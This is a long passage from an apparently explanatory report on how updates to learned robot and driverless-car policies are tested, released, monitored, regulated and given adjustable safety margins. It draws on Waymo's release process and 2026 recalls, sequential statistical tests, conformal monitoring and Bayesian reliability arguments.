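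Replaying a recording becomes misleading once the new policy acts differently from the old one. The warehouse recording ends with the camera 0.15 metres from the worker, but a robot that braked on time would have stopped 0.45 metres away and had a different view. Replay therefore tests a policy's first decision much better than its later ones, and it can't show small errors building up.

In closed-loop simulation, the policy's actions affect its next sensor inputs, and simulated people and vehicles react to the robot. Engineers might discover that the updated robot brakes so hard that a forklift behind runs into it. The results are reliable only if the simulated people behave like real ones. If they always step aside, but one real worker in ten does not, a policy that moves the robot too close to people will look safe.

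*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo runs each candidate release through a set of simulated conflicts and adds up the collisions and serious injuries. The company also records which scenarios are new and which it carried over from earlier releases, because a better total could come from an easier set. The simulator also produces training data, so an error in it could affect both the policy and its test.

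### A permanent set of past failures

Engineers can turn every past failure into a test that each later version must pass. These tests are the most direct protection against old faults returning, but they cover only faults that somebody has already found.

Many learned policies act partly at random, which makes it harder to define what counts as passing. Suppose the set has 200 cases and a new policy handles each correctly 99% of the time. If engineers run each case once, the policy has a 13% chance of passing all 200. They may be tempted to repeat the test until the policy passes, which would defeat the test's purpose. One run per case is also too lenient, because a policy that fails a case 10% of the time will usually pass it. Engineers need 29 runs of that case to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. It makes more sense to run the dangerous cases many times and set the acceptable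 number of failures beforehand.

A policy may also memorise the test if engineers train it on the same 200 clips. To guard against this, they can create versions of each case with the person's clothing, position and timing changed, and keep some of those versions out of training.

### Running the new policy silently

In silent running, often called shadow mode, the new policy runs on a working robot alongside the old one. It receives live sensor readings and proposes actions, but the old policy stays in control. If the two disagree in 500 of 100,000 encounters with people, reviewers can examine those 500 and might find 40 in which the new policy would have braked later. Silent running also shows whether the new policy runs too slowly on the robot's computer and how well it works with current lighting and stock.

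Running the new policy in the background while the old one controls the robot does not show how people respond to the new behaviour. If the new policy plans to pass workers at 0.8 metres instead of 1.2, the log will contain the planned path, but nobody will have stepped back from it or been startled by it. The robot also never reaches the situations that the new policy would have led it into. And if both policies fail to detect the same person, their plans will match, and reviewers will have no reason to look at the event.

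### Release to a few robots, and rollback

People first encounter the new behaviour when the operator releases the update, so starting with a few robots limits the harm if something is wrong. The table shows a hypothetical release to a fleet of 200, with 100 working hours per robot at each stage. The last column shows how frequent a fault must be to have a 95% chance of occurring at least once during the stage.

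| Robots with the update | Total hours | Fault frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | Once in 170 hours |
| 40 | 4,000 | Once in 1,300 hours |
| 200 | 20,000 | Once in 6,700 hours |

A fault that occurs once in 5,000 hours has only a 10% chance of appearing while five robots have the update. Staged release therefore contains frequent faults well, but rare ones will often reach the whole fleet. Five robots on a quiet night shift will reveal fewer faults than five spread across the busiest sites.

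*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo controls a release. The company phases it in across the fleet and in each city, caps the total mileage, and decides how to divide that mileage between cities, where conditions can differ even within the permitted range. For example, one city may get more rain than another. During the early stages, Waymo does extra monitoring to compare the cars' performance with its predictions.

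If the update causes trouble, the operator can roll back to the previous version. Rollback is quick if the robots still have the old software, but it brings back the fault the update was meant to fix, so the operator may need a temporary speed limit at shelf ends until a better version is ready. Engineers should restore the old monitor and alarm thresholds together with the old policy, since thresholds calibrated for the new policy may not suit the old one. Rollback also can't undo changes in people's habits, so workers who have learned to expect earlier braking may keep stepping out in front of robots that once again brake late.

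### Comparing two policies with few trials

Trials on real robots are slow because somebody has to reset the scene each time. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that researchers typically run 10 to 60 trials per setting. With so few trials, the better policy can easily score lower by chance.

Checking the results as they arrive and stopping as soon as the difference looks significant makes a false positive more likely, because each check is another chance for one to occur. If two policies are equally good, an ordinary test with a 5% error rate will wrongly find a difference about 19% of the time when the evaluator checks at 10 evenly spaced points. A sequential test allows for these repeated checks, so the evaluator can stop early without raising the error rate.

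STEP, the sequential test that Snyder and colleagues developed, saves the most trials when the policies being compared have very different success rates. They compared two versions of a towel-folding policy, one of which had trained for longer. Over 50 trials each, the versions succeeded 56% and 92% of the time. STEP would have reached a decision after 19 to 23 trials of each, depending on the maximum number set in advance.

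Small differences are much harder to detect. When the task was to put a carrot on a plate, two policies succeeded 68% and 76% of the time, and STEP could not detect a difference between them after 100 trials each. A conventional one-sided test with a 5% error rate would need about 390 trials of each policy for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

An undecided test does not show that two policies are equally good. The carrot results are compatible with the apparently better policy being 20 percentage points better or 4 points worse. An operator releasing an update often wants to show that the new policy is no worse than the old one. To do this, the operator should first choose the largest acceptable drop in performance, such as two points, and then run enough trials to rule out a larger one.

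Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present a test called N-SCORE, which also works with partial credit. It keeps a running total of evidence that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the total changes according to

$$X_n = X_{n-1}\big(1 + \xi_n\,(r_{1,n} - r_{0,n})\big),$$

where $r_{1,n}$ and $r_{0,n}$ are the new and old policies' scores, from 0 to 1, and $\xi_n$ sets how much each result counts. The software can adjust $\xi_n$ using earlier results but not the current one. For an error rate of 5%, the evaluator stops and declares the new policy better when the total reaches $1/0.05 = 20$. If the new policy is no better, the total does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

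Suppose $\xi_n$ stays at 0.5 and each trial is a success or failure. The total rises by half when only the new policy succeeds, halves when only the old one succeeds, and stays the same when they tie. To reach 20, the total needs eight wins by the new policy with no losses, or ten wins with one loss.

Partial credit can shorten a test because it distinguishes a robot that nearly finishes from one that never moves. The researchers applied STEP, which used success or failure, and N-SCORE, which used partial credit, to existing results from five tasks on real robots. A fixed test had used 500 trials, while STEP needed 376 and N-SCORE needed 286. In simulation, the fixed test used 2,000 trials, STEP 1,280 and N-SCORE 598.

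Engineers often have several retrained versions to choose from. With six versions there are 15 pairs to compare, and dividing a 5% error rate equally leaves 0.33% for each pair, which requires many more trials. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of trials by passing a pair's share of the error rate to the remaining pairs once the test has established which version in that pair is better. It also uses the results so far to choose which version to try next. It can use simulation to predict which pairs will be easy to tell apart, and a wrong prediction makes testing take longer but doesn't invalidate the ranking. In the paper's experiments, the method needed up to 50% fewer robot trials than other statistically rigorous methods.

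These methods compare average scores, and stopping early leaves even fewer runs in which a rare danger could appear. An operator who stops a test of task success early still needs separate evidence of safety.

### A before-and-after comparison

Suppose a fleet records 40 near misses in 10,000 hours before an update and 20 in 10,000 hours after it. If nothing had changed, each of the 60 events would have been equally likely to fall in either period. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

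$$2\sum_{k=0}^{20}\binom{60}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{60} \approx 0.013,$$

or roughly 1 in 100. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 15% to 71%.

Crash counts would provide almost no evidence over the same period. If crashes are a hundred times rarer than near misses, the expected counts are 0.4 before and 0.2 after, and there is a 55% chance of no crashes in either period. The operator would need a million hours in each period to expect 40 crashes before and 20 after. A fleet of 200 robots working eight hours a day would take about 21 months to complete each period.

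The calculation also assumes that near misses are independent. If they came in pairs, perhaps because a worker who steps out once tends to do it again soon, the data would contain only 20 separate incidents before and 10 after. The chance of such a split would be about 10%.

Even a result that chance cannot explain may have a cause other than better decisions by the new policy:

| What else could halve the count | How to check |
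|---|---|
| The robots drive more slowly | Compare near misses at the same speed |
| Routes are easier or shifts quieter | Use the rate per encounter, separately for each site |
| The recording trigger has changed | Run the old trigger on the new data |
| The sensors detect fewer people | Compare the logs with ceiling cameras |
| Workers have become more careful | Watch how they behave around robots with the old software |
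| The period before was unusually bad | Look at a longer history |

Slower driving may be a real safety improvement, but the operator could have achieved it without a new policy by setting a speed limit. A bad month before the update can also explain an apparent improvement, but it is easy to overlook because it is often the reason the operator commissioned the update.

A better comparison runs both versions at the same time, assigning them to robots at random. Suppose the robots that kept the old software recorded 30 near misses per 10,000 hours in the later period, against 20 for the updated ones. Something other than the update would then account for half of the original drop. With 10,000 hours for each group, chance alone would produce a gap of at least this size about one time in five, so the evidence for the update would be much weaker than before. Random assignment still leaves a problem,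 because workers who meet both kinds of robot may treat them alike.

BMW's engineers test individual components so that they don't have to wait for crashes. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the first sensor misses no pedestrians, the second misses one and the third misses two. If the sensors' errors are independent, the car will fail to brake in an estimated one in 91,000 encounters. Testing only the complete car would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach a similar estimate.

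The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If one pedestrian in 10,000 were invisible to all three sensors, the failure rate would be about ten times as high, and a test of 1,000 encounters would probably not reveal the problem. An update that trains the software for all three sensors on the same data could make such shared errors more likely.

### Waymo's acceptance criteria and who decides

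Favarò and colleagues set out the twelve criteria Waymo uses to decide whether a release is ready. Some concern the car's behaviour, and others concern whether the company has finished its safety work.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and reduced those above the risk target |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
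| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests for each requirement, and the risk from any it has not passed |
| Collision avoidance testing | How the car handles conflicts that others cause, compared with a reference model such as an attentive, unimpaired driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers and earlier releases |
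| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | How well the car obeys traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by their worst plausible outcome |
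| Risk management | Whether staff review and resolve remaining risks on time |
| Field safety | Whether monitoring can find new risks and suspend the service if necessary |

The owner of each testing method reports on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board then decides whether to approve the release and on what terms, including the mileage cap and the pace of the rollout. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation.

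No formula combines the twelve results, and no criterion formally outranks the others. Favarò and colleagues argue that nobody can yet combine such different risks into one number. They also report that a single event has sometimes blocked a release. Because the decision rests on judgement, people can respond to something unexpected, but they can also more easily excuse a weak result when a release is late.

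At Waymo, a separate team of safety experts writes the safety case, and another reviewer checks it for bias. All three groups work for the company. Waymo's paper describes the kinds of evidence it considers but gives no numerical targets, so outsiders cannot tell how good a result has to be or whether a particular release met the standard.

### Learning on the robot under a verified controller

Some researchers want a policy to keep learning while the robot works, so there is no finished version to test before release. The safety argument then has to depend on the part of the system that takes over from the policy.

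Cao, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Learning Machine*, build on the Simplex layout described earlier, in which a monitor switches between a high-performance controller and a safe one. Their system lets the learned policy control the robot as long as

$$s^\top P s \le 1,$$

where $s$ measures how far the robot is from its target state and the matrix $P$ sets how much deviation is acceptable. For a walking robot, an illustrative version could be

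$$\left(\frac{\text{speed error}}{0.3}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\text{height error}}{0.15}\right)^2 \le 1.$$

A speed error of 0.2 metres per second and a height error of 0.12 metres together give 1.08, so the verified controller would take over, even though each error is within its own limit.

The verified controller recalculates its response from a physical model of the robot's current state and controls the robot for a set number of steps. The software stores the verified controller's action in place of the unsafe one, and the learned policy trains on the correction. In an ordinary Simplex system, the policy does not learn from being overruled.

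Cao and colleagues tested the system on three machines:

| Machine | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cart balancing a pole, simulated | Friction and disturbances unlike those in earlier training | Stayed within its safety limits, unlike four comparison methods |
| Unitree A1 quadruped, real | 20 runs of 15 seconds, and separate tests with kicks, pushes, dropped loads and computer delays | Stayed within its speed and height limits, while a policy trained only in simulation did not |
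| Unitree Go2 quadruped, simulated | Uneven, icy ground, with a policy trained for the A1 on flat ground | Walked forwards and backwards within its limits |

The cart experiment also tested whether the policy had come to depend on the verified controller. The researchers switched that controller off after a few rounds of learning and ran the policy from ten random starting positions. By the fifth round, the policy kept the cart and pole within their safety limits without help. By the 20th, it also stayed within the stricter limits at which the controller would have taken over.

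These results are promising, but for the quadrupeds they consist largely of a few runs and videos, too few to estimate a failure rate. The mathematical guarantee assumes that the sensors and computer work properly and that the physical model's error stays within a known bound. The limits apply to the robot's own speed and height, but a warehouse robot would need a limit on its distance from people, which depends on detecting them.

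On-robot learning also complicates the checks described above. If 200 robots each learn separately, the operator soon has 200 different policies, and testing one provides little information about the others. The operator could let the robots learn for a week, combine what they have learned into a single candidate, and put that candidate through the normal release process.

### How regulators treat software that changes

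The EU Machinery Regulation will require outside assessment for some learned safety systems. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, these include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". People disagree about what "self-evolving" means. The certification firm Intertek (2025) reads it as covering any trained model, including one that stopped learning before sale. A more literal reading would cover only systems that keep changing in use. That reading would usually exclude a neural network that slows a robot when people come near, because manufacturers usually stop training such a network before they sell it.

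This requirement may not apply to a learned policy that only moves boxes if a separate scanner is responsible for stopping the robot. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes a similar distinction for the EU's AI Act, under which a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks. This gives manufacturers a good reason to keep safety functions separate from the learned policy. It also means a policy can cause most of a robot's near misses without counting as a safety component.

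Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine after sale takes on the manufacturer's duties, which can include a new conformity assessment, as Taylor Wessing's *New rules for machinery products* (2023) explains. Broadly, a physical or digital change is substantial if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures. A manufacturer that plans and assesses its updates in advance may therefore avoid a new assessment, but a warehouse operator that does its own retraining may need one.

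The 2026 regulation also stopped the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems from applying directly to machinery. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers should no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, and these requirements should apply by 2 August 2028.

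For road vehicles, UN Regulation 156 focuses on how a manufacturer manages updates. The approval authority assesses the manufacturer's update process and certifies it for up to three years. The manufacturer must determine whether each update affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority, which may need to extend the approval. If an installation fails, the vehicle must restore the previous version or enter a safe state, but this safeguard doesn't cover software that installs correctly and then drives badly.

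The United States does not require advance government approval of ordinary vehicle designs, although states can require permits for driverless services. California's motor vehicle department approved an amended operating area for Waymo in November 2025, according to a company filing.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get certain changes approved in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan for a surgical robot might allow retraining on images from more hospitals, provided the new model still detects 99% of blood vessels in a fixed test. Using the robot for a different operation would need a new application.

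Advance approval suits changes that a manufacturer can foresee, but near misses often reveal faults that nobody expected. A plan could cover fixes for these faults by permitting a type of change, such as retraining the policy while leaving its safety layer alone. However, the regulator knows less about what it has approved when the permitted type is broader.

### Should regulators approve every update?

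The main argument for requiring approval of each update is that an update's size does not reliably indicate its risk, as the release that introduced Waymo's school-bus fault illustrates. An outside reviewer has less reason than the company to meet a launch date, and may ask about a situation the developers overlooked.

The strongest argument against a long review is that robots keep operating with the old fault until the update is released. Suppose a fleet of 200 robots works a combined 1,600 hours a day, and an update would cut near misses from 40 to 20 per 10,000 hours. Compared with releasing the update immediately, a 60-day review would result in 192 extra near misses, and a five-day review would result in 16.

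A review has to prevent enough harm from bad updates to justify that delay. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious fault that would cause 1,000 near misses before the operator removed it, and reviewers catch half of these faults. Reviews would then prevent an average of 25 near misses per update. A review would be worthwhile if it took five days but not if it took 60. Severity also matters, because preventing one death could justify a delay that leads to many minor near misses.

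Reviewing every update could also encourage companies to save up changes for a few large releases, which would make it harder to trace a new fault to its cause. A regulator would probably have to use the same kinds of tests as the company.

A more practical rule would depend on what the update changes. Regulators could require approval for changes to the safety layer, the operating area or the robot's intended use, and let companies retrain the policy within limits agreed in advance. This would work only if the safety layer protects people from a bad policy. That is a reasonable assumption for a warehouse robot with a certified scanner that can stop it in time. A self-driving car is a harder case, because emergency braking cannot correct every bad decision and much of the car's safety depends on the learned software. Regulators would need the power to stop a car update's rollout and more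 evidence about each release, including the results of the permanent tests and the near-miss rate at each stage of the rollout.

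## Changing safety margins as evidence builds up

After releasing an update, an operator has to decide how large a safety margin the robots still need. In the warehouse example, the operator could limit the robots to half a metre per second at blind shelf ends on the day of the close call. The operator may want to raise that limit if the retrained policy then works well for a month, and may need to add one elsewhere if the robots start braking late there. Software can adjust some margins several times a second, while others need months of records and a human decision.

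### Adaptive conformal inference

Basic conformal prediction sets a threshold once, from past scores, and loses its guarantee when conditions change. In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference, which keeps adjusting the threshold as results come in. Suppose a robot predicts where a worker will be in half a second and draws a range around that position, which should contain the worker 95% of the time. Half a second later, the software checks whether it did and updates a number $a$:

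$$a_{\text{next}} = a + g\,(\text{target} - \text{err}).$$

The target is the accepted share of misses, here 5%. The term err is 1 if the worker was outside the range and 0 otherwise, and $g$ sets how fast the software adjusts. The software makes the next range wide enough to have covered a share $1-a$ of past outcomes, so a smaller $a$ means a wider range. With $g = 0.01$, one miss lowers $a$ by 0.0095 and each success raises it by 0.0005, so 19 successes offset a miss.

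The table shows how the range grows if the robot misses several times in a row, assuming prediction errors follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1 metres.

| Misses in a row | Value of $a$ | Range around the predicted position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.30 m |
| 1 | 4.05% | 0.32 m |
| 3 | 2.15% | 0.38 m |
| 5 | 0.25% | 0.60 m |
| 6 | Below 0 | Unlimited |

After six misses, the range covers every possible position, and a robot that has to stay out of it must stop.

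The unlimited range is also what makes the guarantee work. Once $a$ falls below zero, another miss is impossible, so $a$ can only rise. Once it exceeds one, the range is empty and every outcome is a miss, so $a$ can only fall. Because $a$ stays within these limits, the numbers of misses and successes have to balance in the long run. After $T$ predictions, starting from $a_1$,

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \text{target}\right| \le \frac{\max(a_1,\,1-a_1)+g}{g\,T}.$$

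In the example, the right-hand side is $96/T$. The share of misses can be at most 14.6% after 1,000 predictions and about 6% after 10,000. At ten predictions a second, a robot makes 10,000 in about 17 minutes. The bound holds even if new situations don't resemble old ones.

The guarantee covers only the long-run average, not each situation. If shelf ends account for 5% of a robot's predictions, the robot could miss every time at a shelf end, never miss anywhere else, and still meet its 5% target. The extra buffer also disappears after 19 successes, which take only 1.9 seconds. By the time the robot reaches the next shelf end, the range may be back to its usual size.

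Adaptive conformal inference therefore suits errors that people and robots can survive. If a worker steps a few centimetres outside the predicted range, the robot can brake and the software can widen the next range. But the method adjusts only after a miss, which is too late if the miss leads to a collision. A very low target doesn't solve this. With a target of one in a million and the same $g$, a single miss would make the range unlimited, and the robot would have to stand still for about 28 hours while a million successes brought $a$ back up.

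### Retraining the monitor's predictions

Widening a range makes up for poor predictions but causes more false alarms, so it would be better to improve the predictions as well. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) combines adaptive conformal prediction with incremental learning. Here, incremental learning means retraining the monitor, but not the policy that drives the car, on situations the monitor predicted badly.

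Their monitor works as follows:

1. A neural network predicts the car's path over the next five steps.
2. The software finds the smallest predicted distance to an obstacle and subtracts the required distance.
3. It raises an alarm if the result is smaller than an allowance for prediction error, which adaptive conformal prediction keeps updating.
4. It saves any stretch of driving in which the prediction was badly wrong.
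5. It sorts the saved stretches into groups of similar driving and trains an extra predictor for each group.
6. On later runs, it chooses the predictor whose training data best match the current driving.

Keeping the original predictor matters because retraining can cause forgetting, where a predictor gets worse at cases it used to handle well. In one test, the retrained predictor did better on the hard parts of the course but worse on the rest, so the monitor needed both predictors.

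The researchers tested the monitor on two simulated cars, a small one in a hallway and a race car in traffic. They changed the conditions after training, for example by removing some of the small car's laser readings. Each cell below gives the share of safety violations the monitor caught, followed by the share of its alarms that were correct.

| Change after training | Basic conformal prediction | Adaptive | Adaptive, with incremental learning |
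|---|---|---|---|
| Small car loses 5 of 21 laser rays | 56%, 85% | 56%, 92% | 94%, 76% |
| Small car has heavy noise in its laser readings | 90%, 79% | 96%, 61% | 98%, 79% |
| Race car meets up to five other cars instead of one | 90%, 67% | 97%, 54% | 98%, 59% |

With noisy readings or more traffic, the adaptive method caught more violations than the basic one but raised more false alarms. Adding incremental learning removed some of those false alarms. With missing laser rays, the adaptive method alone caught no more violations than the basic one. Adding incremental learning increased the share caught from 56% to 94% and lengthened the average warning from about three steps to nearly five, although a larger share of the alarms were false.

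Lin and colleagues found that the adaptive method's long-run error rate stayed within the theoretical bounds in their tests, yet the method missed 44% of violations in the test with missing laser rays. Most moments in a run are safe, so a monitor can meet the guarantee on average while failing at the dangerous ones. The share of moments in which the cars kept a safe distance also dropped suddenly in difficult places such as sharp corners.

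The study gave its monitor an exact map and the exact position of every obstacle. If a real robot fails to detect a worker, it can't predict its distance to that worker, and neither a wider range nor a retrained predictor would help.

### What a record without harm can show

A speed limit that protects people from serious injury needs different evidence, because the operator can't wait for injuries and adjust afterwards. The operator can count hours without harm, but this evidence builds up slowly. As with near misses, zero injuries in $T$ hours gives a 95% upper limit of about $3/T$ on the hourly injury rate, because the chance of no injuries at a steady rate $\lambda$ is $e^{-\lambda T}$, which is 5% when $\lambda T$ is about 3.

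Zero injuries in a million hours leaves an upper limit on the injury rate of about three per million hours. A fleet of 200 robots working eight hours a day takes 625 days to run a million hours. To lower the limit to one per million hours, the fleet would need more than five years without an injury.

Even a robot that is safe enough to pass will often fail such a test. If its true rate is exactly one injury per million hours, it has only a 5% chance of completing three million hours without one. A robot ten times as safe would have a 74% chance.

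Strictly speaking, an update restarts the count, because the hours were logged with the old software and the new software may behave differently. If the operator of this fleet releases an update every 30 days, the fleet runs each version for only 48,000 hours. Having no injuries in that time is still consistent with a rate of about 62 injuries per million hours. Koopman and Wagner doubt that any developer could afford to repeat a full campaign of road testing before every update. They also warn that changing a car's software partway through a campaign, or driving mostly easy miles, undermines the result.

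### Carrying evidence over to an update

Starting from zero with each new version ignores useful information, because most of the software may be unchanged and the new version may have passed thousands of tests. Conservative Bayesian inference, which grew out of work that Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood and colleagues published in 2011, lets an operator use some of this evidence while making few assumptions about the rest.

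In a common form of the method, the operator states a confidence $\theta$ that the injury rate is no higher than some low value $\varepsilon$, before seeing the new version's record. The operator wants to show that the rate is at most a higher value $p$. An ordinary Bayesian calculation would need a probability for every possible rate. The conservative version needs only $\theta$ and assumes the least favourable spread of belief that is consistent with it. All the confidence sits at exactly $\varepsilon$, and all the doubt sits just above $p$, where a bad robot would be hardest to recognise. After $t$ hours without an injury,

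$$P(\lambda \le p) \ge \frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon t}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon t} + (1-\theta)e^{-pt}}.$$

Suppose the operator is 95% confident that the old software causes at most one injury per million hours, and 95% confident that the update has not raised the rate. The two 5% doubts add up to at most 10%, so the operator can be at least 90% confident that the new software also causes at most one injury per million hours. The table shows how many injury-free hours the new software would need for 95% confidence that its rate is at most three per million.

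| Confidence in the new version at the start | Hours needed | Days for 200 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.47 million | 920 |
| 80% | 0.78 million | 490 |
| 90% | 0.37 million | 230 |

Starting with 90% confidence cuts the wait from 625 days to about 230. Starting with 50%, the conservative method takes longer than counting from zero, so weak evidence about the old version does not help here.

The calculation assumes that injuries are independent and occur at a steady rate, and that the new version meets the same mix of situations as the old one. The formula also stops applying after the first injury. The hardest assumption to justify is the 95% confidence that the update has not made the robot less safe. If one of an operator's last 20 updates raised the injury rate, the operator could claim about 95% at most without special evidence, and Waymo's school-bus fault shows that a serious regression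 can pass a company's tests. Even with this method, 230 days is too long for a team that releases an update every month.

### Safety performance indicators

Operators can get evidence faster by testing the claims the safety case depends on. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires companies to monitor the safety case with safety performance indicators. Each indicator compares a measured quantity with a threshold and is tied to one claim. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain that if the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is false.

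For the warehouse robots, an indicator could look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The policy brakes too late for at most one in 1,000 people who step out at shelf ends |
| Measurement | Times the fallback had to stop the robot, in the latest 20,000 such encounters |
| Threshold | 30 |
| Response | Limit speed at shelf ends to 0.5 m/s and look for the cause |

The claim allows 20 late stops in 20,000 encounters. The threshold is set higher, at 30, to allow for chance. A fleet that only just meets the claim would reach 30 about 2% of the time. If the count is 18 in one period, 23 in the next and 34 after an update, the operator has to widen the margin even though nobody has been hurt. If each robot has one such encounter an hour, the fleet needs less than two weeks to collect 20,000 encounters, but 625 days to collect a million hours.

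Late stops are a leading indicator because they can give warning before anyone is harmed, while injuries are a lagging indicator. UL 4600 does not allow companies to rely only on lagging indicators. It also requires them to consider whether an update calls for new indicators, and to record which version of the product each measurement came from.

A claim can be false even when its indicator looks fine, for example because the robots fail to detect some people. Ratiu and colleagues suggest checking the indicators themselves, for instance by looking for losses that occurred without a warning from any lower-level indicator.

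A robot also cannot directly measure some quantities while it works. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators*, give the example of a car's chance of failing to detect a pedestrian. They suggest indirect measures, such as the perception model's uncertainty, the weather and the time of day. These can indicate that detection has become harder, but not how many pedestrians the car missed.

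A company's response depends on how much the risk has risen. Ratiu and colleagues describe options ranging from lowering the speed to closing part of the operating area to grounding the whole fleet. The company may also have to change the training data, the software or the safety case.

### Acting before anyone is hurt

Koopman and Wagner argue that companies have a duty to respond to near misses because they deploy self-driving cars before they can know how safe the cars are. Only large-scale driving can settle the question, so a company can't use the results to justify starting it. They would accept less certainty at the start in exchange for strict monitoring afterwards. A company would need a reasonable, tested expectation of safety before launch, and would then have to investigate every incident, including near misses, because waiting for a clear trend in crashes would mean letting people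 get hurt to collect the data.

A hypothetical fault in the warehouse fleet shows how much the timing of changes to safety margins matters. On average, it causes one injury every 100,000 hours and one near miss every 5,000 hours.

| The operator acts after | Average wait | Chance of an injury by then |
|---|---|---|
| The first near miss | 3 days | 5% |
| The fifth near miss | 16 days | 22% |
| The first injury | 63 days | 100% |

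The figures apply only if the same fault causes both the near misses and the injuries, and if the operator can recognise five near misses as one problem. Recognising this may take a reviewer some time if the near misses happen at different sites.

Koopman and Wagner acknowledge that a company could use the promise of later updates as an excuse to release a poor product. They respond that companies need a strong safety culture, along with sound engineering and as much testing as is practical before launch. Outsiders would find it hard to check a company's culture, so published indicators and thresholds would make it easier to trust a company that relies on later updates.

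### Why widen quickly and narrow slowly?

When an operator suspects a fault, it usually makes sense to widen the margin at once, before confirming the cause. Suppose the speed limit at shelf ends costs \$600 a day in late deliveries, and an injury costs \$1 million. If the fault is real, the fleet can expect an injury every 63 days, or about \$16,000 of harm a day. The limit is therefore worthwhile if there is more than about a 4% chance that the fault is real, and a single well-recorded near miss could easily put the chance above that. Acting early also makes sense because injuries are irreversible, while the operator can lift an unnecessary limit the next day.

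Narrowing the margin takes longer, using the same figures. After the update, engineers might think there is a 20% chance that the fault remains. To bring that down to 4%, the robots would have to work about 9,000 hours in total at a higher speed without a near miss. This would take 40 robots four weeks.

Those hours have to come from robots running at the higher speed. At half a metre per second, a robot may stop in time even if its policy brakes late, so a year without trouble at that speed would be weak evidence for removing the limit. The operator can learn something from the policy's proposed braking times at the lower speed, but eventually some robots have to run with the smaller margin.

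Good results also cannot justify a margin too small for the robot to stop before it meets a worker who keeps walking towards it at one metre per second. The separation required depends on the robot's speed.

| Robot's speed at the shelf end | Separation needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.72 m |
| 0.8 m/s | 1.11 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.40 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 2.25 m |

The worker in the example appeared 1.5 metres from the robot. A month of good results might support a speed limit of 0.8 metres per second, if the protective field reaches far enough. A speed of 1.5 metres per second would still be unsafe at that shelf end, however many hours passed without an incident, because the robot could not stop in time if its policy failed.

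### Waymo's flooded roads and closed freeways

In spring 2026 Waymo restricted its cars' operation three times before it had a software fix, once because of flooded roads and twice because of freeway work zones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, on 20 April, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads.

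Four days later, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The company was still developing the final remedy, according to NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). By then, the restriction had protected passengers for three weeks. One event justified the restriction because losing control in deep water could be serious, so the company did not need to know how often such floods occur.

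The amended report to NHTSA on the freeway work zone recall shows that Waymo had already restricted freeway driving once by May, when the seven cars drove into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars drive past ramp-closure signs into work zones in Phoenix, six times in all |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the events and restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
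| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 June | It begins to install updated software |
| 25 June | It begins to resume freeway driving |
| 29 June | All vehicles capable of driverless operation have the update |

NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) confirms that the restriction was an interim measure while Waymo developed the remedy. The company did not reopen every area at once. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported on 30 July that the cars would return to Bay Area freeways within days.

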